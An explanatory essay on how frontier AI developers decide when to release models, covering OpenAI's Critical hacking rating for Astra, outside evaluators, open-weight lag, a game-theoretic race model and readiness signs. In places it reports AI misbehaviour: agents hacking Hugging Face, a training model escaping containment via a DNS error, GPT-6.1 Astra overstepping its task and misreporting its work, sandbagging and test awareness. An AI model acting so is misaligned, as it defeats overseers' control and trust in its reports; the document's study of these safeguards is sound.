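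Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Google's internal governance bodies must find the case adequate before the company releases the model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It concedes that safety cases for AI cannot yet match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power.

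### Astra, from August to November 2026

OpenAI first faced the Critical threshold in August 2026. It had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Then tests of Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in, gave unexpectedly strong results. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools.

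The *Preparedness Framework* also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text contains no such standard, and OpenAI expected to write one before any model reached Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown, and some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could answer that it was specifying the missing safeguards as it went, and that Critical capability was still only a possibility. But its own practice is to assume the worse answer when unsure, so the halt should have applied from the first day.

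On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that it would revise the framework. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Staff were expected to stop any activity that set off a top-priority alarm unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, gave no date for the remaining work to resume and said people would have to wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

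The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

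OpenAI also tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding computers instead of solving its task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

The 8.5% of jailbreaks that Astra did not refuse would still have had to get past filters and account monitoring, so the figure does not measure how many attacks would succeed. OpenAI gave no pass mark with these results, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have kept Astra off the market.

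GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying users got access over the next few days. The most advanced hacking functions remained limited to a small group of testers.

Less than three weeks later, on 20 September, a containment measure failed. A research model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, and got limited access to the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for 11 days. In August the company had said it designed its new network controls so that no single compromise could open the way to the internet. The engineers probably believed this, and the failure shows why a developer has to attack its own safeguards before counting them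 as passed.

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for launch in October. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*), but it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within the scope of its task and in telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI did put the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on sale.

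GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

| What waited | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models | After the July break-in | 2 weeks |
| The largest training run | On hold by 18 August, restarted on 28 August | At least 10 days |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | From the 7 August warning to 3 September | 27 days |
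| Training and testing of the strongest models | From 20 September | 11 days |
| A successor to GPT-6 Astra | From a planned October launch to 17 November | Between 17 and 47 days |

The 27 days overstate the delay to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time to prepare the launch anyway.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a standard can stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the launch even though it had a finished model, a launch month and a developer conference the next day. The standard itself is less clear. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed partly over how it reported its work. Yet thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra was much better than GPT-6.1 Astra and only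 slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether that is the explanation or OpenAI lowered its standard.

### Abilities that tests miss

A release condition based on a test is only as reliable as the test. On biology, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's High-level tests and slightly higher on the Critical-level ones. Among outside testers, SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. OpenAI kept the biology rating at High, and thezvi thinks the model probably doesn't deserve a Critical rating but is not confident. Irregular, a company that tested the model's hacking ability, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

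When competent testers disagree this much, a developer shouldn't decide whether to release a model based on a single test score. It can require tests by several groups and base its decision on the most worrying credible result. This safety margin will sometimes hold back a safe model.

A developer can also pass a test by repeating it. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the developer keeps submitting new versions that are all still dangerous. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one of the first five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer will usually fix something between attempts, and a real fix lowers this probability. But if the developer trains the model on cases resembling the test, the score improves more than the model's safety does. Before releasing a shelved model's successor, the developer should therefore run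 tests that it has not used to improve the model.

### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave more carefully when it suspects it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

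Test awareness can lead to a bad release decision in two ways. In a test of dangerous ability, the model may do worse than it could, which is called sandbagging, so the developer leaves out safeguards the model needs. In a test of behaviour, the model may act better than it would with real users.

If dangerous models recognise a safety test and hide the problem, a pass can become much weaker evidence of safety, though it looks the same to the developer. Suppose that 20 out of 100 candidate models are dangerous and a test catches 16 of them. If every safe model passes, 84 models pass, and 4 of them (about 5%) are dangerous. Now suppose that 8 of the 16 models the test would have caught recognise it and hide the problem. Then 92 models pass, and 12 of them (about 13%) are dangerous.

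A model that remarks on being tested may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, so the 96% figure doesn't by itself show that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on the biology tests because it detected that it was being evaluated. That would fit the scores, but so would ordinary variation between versions, or a model that is no better at biology.

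Developers have fewer ways to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming on tests. They have relied on reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. It was also able to underperform on tests without getting caught when researchers instructed it to. Nobody found it doing so unprompted, and OpenAI judged it better aligned than Sol overall.

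The *Preparedness Framework* has a sensible response to sandbagging, which is to find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume the highest ability the model could plausibly have. Developers can't do the same for behaviour, because if they assumed the worst plausible behaviour they would never release anything. They have to make the tests harder to recognise, which basing simulations on real conversations can help with, or watch the model in real work. OpenAI did some of both for GPT-6 Astra, running it through more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

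*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from its scores on everyday tasks. The objection is right about rare, high-stakes situations, which hardly appear in everyday coding. It applies less to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model's failures were everyday ones, such as overstepping its task and misreporting its work. Failing everyday tests is a good reason to hold a model back, even though passing them is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

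### A threshold has two sides, access has many

Under a capability threshold, a model just below the line gets the same treatment as one far below it, though the first might cross the line as soon as somebody connects it to a better tool. Models above the highest threshold also all get the same rating. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical in hacking, so when GPT-6.2 Astra turned out to be somewhat better at it, OpenAI had no higher level to move it to. thezvi suggests there should perhaps be one.

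Access, by contrast, comes in degrees. OpenAI released Astra with its hacking abilities mostly blocked for the general public, blocked more tightly for accounts it considered risky, and opened further for selected testers. The figures behind Astra's Critical rating came from the unlocked version. Whether Astra was safe to release therefore depended on who would get it and which functions they could use.

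The *Preparedness Framework* bases its threshold on the model's ability, but its advisory group judges safeguards for a particular planned deployment, and a major change such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights requires a new judgement. A developer could go further and set a separate condition for each expansion of access. It might admit vetted security experts once it can monitor all their sessions, and the public once its filters have withstood a month of attacks by outside testers. Each condition would match the risk that the next step adds, and a model that failed the last condition could still be useful at an earlier stage.

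### Outside assessors

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, built most of the tests, judged the results and decided on the release. It can also change the tests. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations since the launch, and it added the model's results on the new versions. Improving tests is normal and publishing the change is good practice, but "passed" then refers only to the tests the company was using at the time. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that AI laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and he asked Congress for mandatory national standards.

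Outside testers have long had early access to models, usually for a short time and through the same interface customers use. In autumn 2026 the companies began to give them internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

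OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
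- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way towards it, OpenAI would notice.

These are the right claims to check, because a model that can tell when it is being tested could pass an ordinary evaluation even if one of them were false. Training records are much harder for a model to fake than test answers.

The terms limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that these agreements fall short of the employee-level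 access Sam Altman pledged on 12 September.

They also came too late for GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched the day after the signing. Even an assessor who can publish a damning report can't stop a launch. Embedding outsiders makes it harder for a company to misreport whether a model met the standard, but the company still chooses the standard.

### Rough standards, often revised

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that developers should not wait for more reliable tests and more precise thresholds before binding themselves to safety standards. Holden Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and he discloses in the essay that he is married to Anthropic's president.

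He starts with how other industries handle risk. Nuclear regulators quantify the risks of a limited set of accidents, and drug regulators generally demand trials with outcomes chosen in advance. AI has no comparable record, because dangerous models cannot be studied before they exist, so mature standards could take decades. Companies can get there faster by publishing rough rules, trying them out and fixing what fails, as they do with their products. He wants critics to focus less on the rules' lack of rigour and more on whether companies revise them often and resolve the questions they left open.

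The Astra episode supports him on the main point. OpenAI set the Critical threshold when no model came close to it, and called its earliest thresholds speculative. Even so, the threshold was precise enough in August 2026 that the company slowed down within a day of reaching its conclusion. Without it, staff would have had to argue about what counted as dangerous when they already had a model they wanted to sell.

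But revision can loosen safety rules as well as tighten them. Customers complain when a product fails, but when a safety rule is too loose, often nobody notices until something goes wrong. A rule that is too strict costs the company money straight away, so a company that revises its rules based on experience will hear mostly about the strict ones. OpenAI tightened its rules after Hugging Face because it had suffered a public failure. Anthropic loosened its rules in February 2026.

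Karnofsky's test of frequent revision should also require that a developer not loosen a rule while it has a model waiting that the looser rule would let through. OpenAI's changes in August were mostly stricter, but its case is still awkward by this standard because it settled what Critical safeguards meant for Astra while preparing to launch Astra.

### A standard compared with a date

If OpenAI had promised to wait 90 days after its 7 August warning, it would have released GPT-6 Astra on 5 November, nine weeks later than it did. It would also have had less reason to hurry the safeguards, since finishing them early would not have brought the release forward. Under a rule of 30 days' notice, OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule with its faults.

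Safety standards are hard for businesses because they set no end date. A company that has announced a launch month has booked computing power, briefed customers and promised investors growth. Telling those customers and investors that the model will take "as long as it takes" is honest but unsatisfactory. OpenAI eased this problem in October by selling the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that developers can accept a strict standard more easily if they have several models at different levels of ability.

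Competition makes safety standards less reliable when each developer judges its own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic may well have been right about its models, but a self-imposed standard most delays the company that applies it most strictly, whereas a date set by law would delay both equally. That is one reason the *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

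A safety standard is also much harder to check than a date, because outsiders need the pass marks, the results and some assurance that the tests were sound. If the developer publishes only the verdict, it can declare the tests passed whenever its marketing department is ready. Publishing the pass marks in advance, as with any release condition, guards against this. The developer can also give customers a date for its next release decision instead of a launch date, so they know when to expect news even if the answer is no.

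## External conditions: rivals, copies and public readiness

A release condition can depend on what other people have done, as well as on dates and the developer's own safety tests. A developer might hold a model back until a rival has published something similar, or until the people who would face its misuse have prepared. These conditions are harder to write down because the developer can't bring them about alone and often can't tell whether they have been met.

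### What a copy changes

Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one will soon be available elsewhere. The marginal-risk test therefore uses the difference that release would make, which is the harm expected if the developer releases the model minus the harm expected if it doesn't.

Suppose a hacking model would produce 10 units of harm and 8 units of benefit a month if anyone could use it. With no rivals, the developer should keep it private. But suppose somebody else will publish the weights of an equally capable model in six months. Withholding the first model until then prevents 60 units of harm and gives up 48 units of benefit. After that, withholding it prevents almost no harm, because attackers will use the rival model, and customers still lose whatever they would gain from having the first model instead.

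When comparing its model with those already released, a developer has to consider how people can access them as well as what they can do. A hosted model with filters and account checks adds little risk if attackers can already download an equally capable model. Publishing weights adds a lot of risk when rivals offer only hosted versions, even though the ability is "already available".

The result also depends on the baseline, and OpenAI uses two in its *Preparedness Framework*. It compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether the model gives dangerous help with biology, so the rating doesn't fall when rivals catch up. To decide whether its safeguards are good enough, OpenAI also considers how much risk other companies' models already create.

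A baseline that moves with the market lets risk build up. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have added five points. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's from 2021, makes the total visible.

A prediction that others will copy a model is a much weaker reason to release it than an existing copy, as the unpublished replicas of GPT-2 showed. Releasing a model can speed up copying, because rivals can train on its answers. Two developers can also each justify a release by pointing to the other's plans, even though both would rather have waited.

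### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the copies that matter most, since nobody can withdraw them and users can remove their safeguards. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag behind closed models on an index of general ability. For each one, he looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

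On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown daily since then and will shrink when someone publishes a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure is more useful for deciding whether to withhold a model, because that is how long people had to wait to download one as good as Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

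The lag seems to be longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

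| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A single test can show a much shorter lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Mythos Preview appeared. On that test, keeping Mythos Preview from the public delayed public access to similar capabilities by about four months. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in warnings about open ones, but its result is broadly in line with AISI's.

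The real lag may be longer than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If METR's early-2026 estimate of a two-month internal lead still holds, a developer may know about a hacking ability eight or nine months before an open-weight model has it.

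The lag of Chinese models could grow to as much as nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and closed developers have made their models harder to distil. A developer can therefore lengthen its own lead by protecting its model against distillation, so this external condition is partly under its control.

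A developer that withholds a hacking model can currently expect to keep the ability out of attackers' hands for about half a year. Withholding it for much longer needs a different justification. Attackers without expensive hardware may have to wait longer, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips catch up with the best models within a year.

### A model of the race

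A developer may also release early because it fears that a rival will release first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that its author calls preliminary, models this fear formally.

Two firms start developing a model at the same moment, and each chooses when to release. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

e^(−*rt*) · *v*(*q*(*t*)) · *s*

Here *q* is the model's quality, which rises with development time but at a slowing rate, and *v* is what customers will pay for that quality. The factor e^(−*rt*) reduces the value of later income. The market share *s* depends only on which firm is first. In the preprint's main example, the first firm gets 70% of the market and the second 30%, or each gets half if they tie.

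Releasing a model also harms other people, and Qi assumes that this harm falls as quality rises. The firms ignore the harm, but a planner acting for society would count it against release and would not care which firm came first.

In the example, quality is 1 − e^(−*t*), harm is the square of whatever quality is still missing, and *r* is 0.1. Time has no particular unit. The race then works as follows:

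1. A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, when quality has reached 91% and further improvement no longer makes up for the lost time.
2. A firm that lets its rival go first can still release at 2.40 and take 30% of the market, which is worth about 0.21.
3. Being first brings 70%, so even a poor model earns more than 0.21 once its quality passes about 32%. That happens at time 0.38.
4. Whatever later date one firm plans, the other gains by releasing just before it. The planned dates move forward until 0.38, where going first is worth no more than going second.

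For society, the best release time is 2.64, when quality is 93%. Qi compares several policies for getting closer to it.

| Policy | Release time | Quality at release | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.109 |
| Credible voluntary commitments | 2.40 | 91% | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.705 |
| Mandatory delay of 0.19 after announcement | 0.38 | 17% | −1.144 |

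A minimum standard reaches the best outcome because neither firm can beat its rival by selling a half-finished model. The tax makes a poor model less profitable, but the firms still race for the reward of coming first. Commitments work almost as well as the standard if both firms believe them and a firm that breaks its promise is punished.

Commitments and the standard give similar results because nearly all the damage in this example comes from the race. Stopping the race raises the value to society from −0.587 to 0.702, and making the firms take account of harm adds only another 0.003.

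Qi claims that a mandatory delay makes things worse. Under such a rule, a firm must announce that its model is finished, stop developing it, and wait a fixed time before releasing it. To keep its place in the race, Qi argues, the firm will announce earlier by the length of the delay. The model then comes out at the same time as it would have without the rule, but with less development.

### Where the model fails

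The claim about delays doesn't follow from the preprint's equations. A mandatory delay pushes back both firms' income by the same amount, so it shrinks both by the same factor. That factor cancels out when a firm compares going first with going second. The best time to announce therefore stays at 0.38, the release moves to 0.57, and quality is still 32%. Qi cancels the factor in the appendix but still concludes that the firms announce at 0.19.

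Qi adds that delays would help if firms could keep improving their models while they waited. In Qi's model, this holds only for long delays. If the delay is shorter than 0.38, each firm would announce early and release exactly when it would have without the rule.

A delay can still lower quality if one rival is exempt from it. Suppose a company must wait 30 days before release and expects an exempt foreign competitor to launch on 1 June. To launch first, the company has to freeze its model by the beginning of May and give up a month of improvements. Regulators should worry about this case, but it results from unequal rules rather than from waiting periods themselves.

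The equilibrium has a second mistake. Qi has both firms releasing at 0.38, where a firm that ties with its rival earns about 0.15, but a firm that waits until 2.40 earns 0.21. One firm should therefore release early and the other should wait, which roughly halves the loss to society. This also undermines Qi's prediction that releases will cluster. As evidence for clustering, Qi cites four major models that came out "within six days" in November 2025, but the listed dates run from 12 to 24 November. Even a real cluster could have other causes, such as companies receiving the same new chips at about the same time.

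The most serious problem with applying Qi's model is its assumption about harm. Qi treats quality as one number and assumes that a better AI model is a safer one. This is reasonable for faults such as wrong answers but backwards for misuse, because an AI model that is better at hacking is more useful to hackers. By Qi's measure, GPT-6 Astra was safer than its predecessors because it was better, yet it was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

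The argument for standards still holds if the standard covers safety rather than general quality, since no firm could then get ahead by skipping safety work. But someone has to know where to set the standard and how to measure it. Qi acknowledges that a standard set too high causes excessive delay, that a standard nobody can define has the same effect as a delay, and that firms may release first in countries with no standard.

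The model assumes that the first firm to release keeps 70% of customers even if the second has a far better product. If customers switch easily, being first is worth less and the firms wait longer. Adding competitors makes firms release sooner. With a third firm, and the losers sharing the remaining 30%, the earliest release moves from 0.38 to about 0.17. Qi concludes that a concentrated industry would be safer, but the model leaves out what people lose when a few companies control a technology.

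Staged release appears only in an extension, where a firm first releases to a fraction of the market and learns about the risks. Starting small is best for safety, but stages become fewer and shorter as the reward for coming first grows. That seems right when a preview earns the company few customers, but it is less clear when the preview wins large contracts and publicity, because the company then gets much of the reward before general availability.

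Recent evidence on the race is mixed. Fear of coming second is a real pressure, but a company can sometimes resist it. Qi cites the "Code Red" that Sam Altman declared inside OpenAI in December 2025, after a Google model overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. But in autumn 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals kept selling their models.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Two of the leading developers have changed their safety rules to take account of competitors. OpenAI added a clause on marginal risk to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also:

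- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict filters mostly inconvenience honest customers.

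Critics saw the clause as a way for OpenAI to escape its safety commitments. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that it could change any of its safety promises.

The conditions are stricter than that criticism suggests. If every developer had the same clause, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, because each would need to point to a less careful rival. But if a rival has no such rule and almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the requirement to be "more protective" by doing very little, and the only real protection left would be its own judgement that overall risk won't rise.

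Anthropic's researchers found that they could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities. If GLM-5.3 counts as High in hacking, OpenAI could argue that the clause applies to its own models of similar strength. But GLM-5.3 would be a bad reason to loosen the safeguards on Astra, which is far more capable, because attackers could not get the same help from GLM-5.3. The clause would be safer if it said explicitly that a rival's model justifies weaker safeguards only for models no more dangerous than that one. OpenAI has had a chance to add this since it began rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

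### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, when its safety measures lagged behind the models' abilities. Qi reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories continued. Qi reads the change as confirmation that even the firm most committed to safety can't hold back on its own.

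According to the preprint's equations, one of the two firms can end the race without reducing its own earnings by credibly promising not to release before 2.40. The other firm can then be first whenever it likes, so it does best by waiting until just before 2.40. The firm that made the promise takes 30% of the market, worth 0.21, which is exactly what it would have earned in the race.

Kaplan's argument is much stronger with three firms. If one steps back, the other two still race each other, and the earliest release stays at about 0.17. The real industry has more than three serious developers, so a pause by Anthropic would probably not have slowed the others much.

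Stopping could still have helped in ways that the model leaves out. A company that stops doesn't add its own model's risks, including accidents during training that no rival's model would have caused. If the company is in the lead, stopping also deprives rivals of a model to distil. A promise to pause only if others do gives every company a reason to wait for somebody else to go first.

Kaplan's reason is much harder to check than OpenAI's clause because it depends on what rivals would do, while the clause depends on something a rival has already released, which outsiders can examine. A better replacement for a unilateral promise would be an agreement that names the other developers and the conditions under which all of them stop. OpenAI has moved towards this idea. In September 2026, Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and offered to work on them with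 other laboratories before any law requires it.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time before copies arrive an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee that attackers will have a particular ability, and ends when the ability is widely available.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, so governments can keep track of the few organisations able to do it, but that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. The ability that would let a novice attack a power grid is one such fixed level, so controls on it would have to cover more and more people with ever smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until the traces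 in ordinary soil were enough.

Developers can lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can end it later by keeping new abilities private for a while, which Toner supports, or start it earlier by forecasting better, for example by running trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous laboratory work. If an open-weight copy will arrive seven months after a closed model, a public warning three months before the closed model's release extends the buffer from seven months to ten.

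Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) develop a broader version of this idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling the technology itself gets harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more dangerous, leaving no buffer. She also doesn't expect adaptation to work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to anything like that.

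### How anyone could tell that society is ready

A developer could make public readiness a condition of release, but it would need signs of readiness that outsiders can check. Toner, who doesn't claim to be an expert on defences, suggests several, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and planning for recovery from large cyberattacks. Some of these could become measurable signs of readiness.

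| Possible sign | Main weakness | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DNA suppliers reject disguised test orders for dangerous sequences | An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, or a machine of their own | Fairly good |
| Hospitals and utilities restore their systems within a set time in unannounced drills | Those that agree to take part are probably the best prepared | Moderate |
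| Health agencies detect a simulated outbreak within a set number of days | Staff may know that an exercise is coming, and real outbreaks vary | Moderate |
| A law requires the defence | Companies may not comply, or may operate elsewhere | Weak |
| Reported misuse of the previous model stays flat as its use grows | Many attacks go unreported, and the older model lacked the new ability | Weak |
| Organisations say in surveys that they are prepared | Most have never had to find out | Very weak |

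The better signs of readiness come from testing what happens when someone tries an attack or a recovery. California's bill on DNA orders, which OpenAI endorsed in September 2026, would require suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening rules. Passing it would be a useful step, but a developer would learn much more by having a trusted laboratory place a hundred disguised orders and count how many went through.

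Average readiness can be misleading. If 950 of a country's 1,000 hospitals can recover quickly from an attack, attackers can still look for the other 50. A release condition should therefore set a minimum for the worst-prepared organisations that matter, or at least require a plan for them. Meeting such a condition is demanding. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes the warning that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't.

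A readiness condition also affects how hard people prepare. If a developer promises to wait until every hospital is ready, a hospital that does nothing faces no penalty. An announced date puts more pressure on people to prepare, even though it doesn't depend on their progress. Whichever rule the developer chooses, someone without a product to sell should run the tests.

The condition also needs an end point, because society may never be fully ready, and the natural one is the arrival of an open-weight copy. If a developer finds in January that its unreleased model gives novices dangerous help, and expects a copy in August, it could publish a warning in January and hold the model back until the disguised orders fail or somebody else publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. The condition should depend on the copy's actual arrival, not the August forecast, because such forecasts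 have been wrong by months. Once the copy is out, a hosted version with good safeguards adds little to the danger, and the work of preparing for the danger has to continue whether or not the developer releases its model.

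## Giving defenders a model before everyone else

Software security already has a routine for warning people who need to prepare for a danger before others hear of it. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately and publish the details about 90 days later. The maker uses that time to write a fix, or patch, and send it to users. If the patch is ready early, researchers typically publish around 45 days after its release, to give users time to install it. Anthropic follows this convention for flaws its models find.

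### Why the deadline is neither zero nor endless

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled how long a coordinator should keep a flaw secret when the software maker decides when to patch it. The best deadline in their model is long enough for the maker to write the patch but short enough to make it hurry, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a maker needs 30 days to write a patch if it hurries and 200 days if it doesn't. It loses 5 units by hurrying, and 20 units of reputation if the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready. With no deadline, the maker takes 200 days to save the 5 units, and users are exposed in the meantime to anyone who finds the flaw independently. With immediate publication, the maker hurries, but for 30 days every attacker knows about a flaw that no user can repair. With a 90-day deadline, the maker hurries because it would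 rather lose 5 units than 20, and users have 60 days to install the patch before the details are published.

This works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw and are unlikely to find it before the patch is ready. They must also need a while to work out what the patch repaired by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is undermining these conditions. Many people with the same model can now find the same flaw cheaply, so a researcher's silence protects users much less, and the time from a patch to a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. The model's developer can still give defenders a head start by letting them use the model first.

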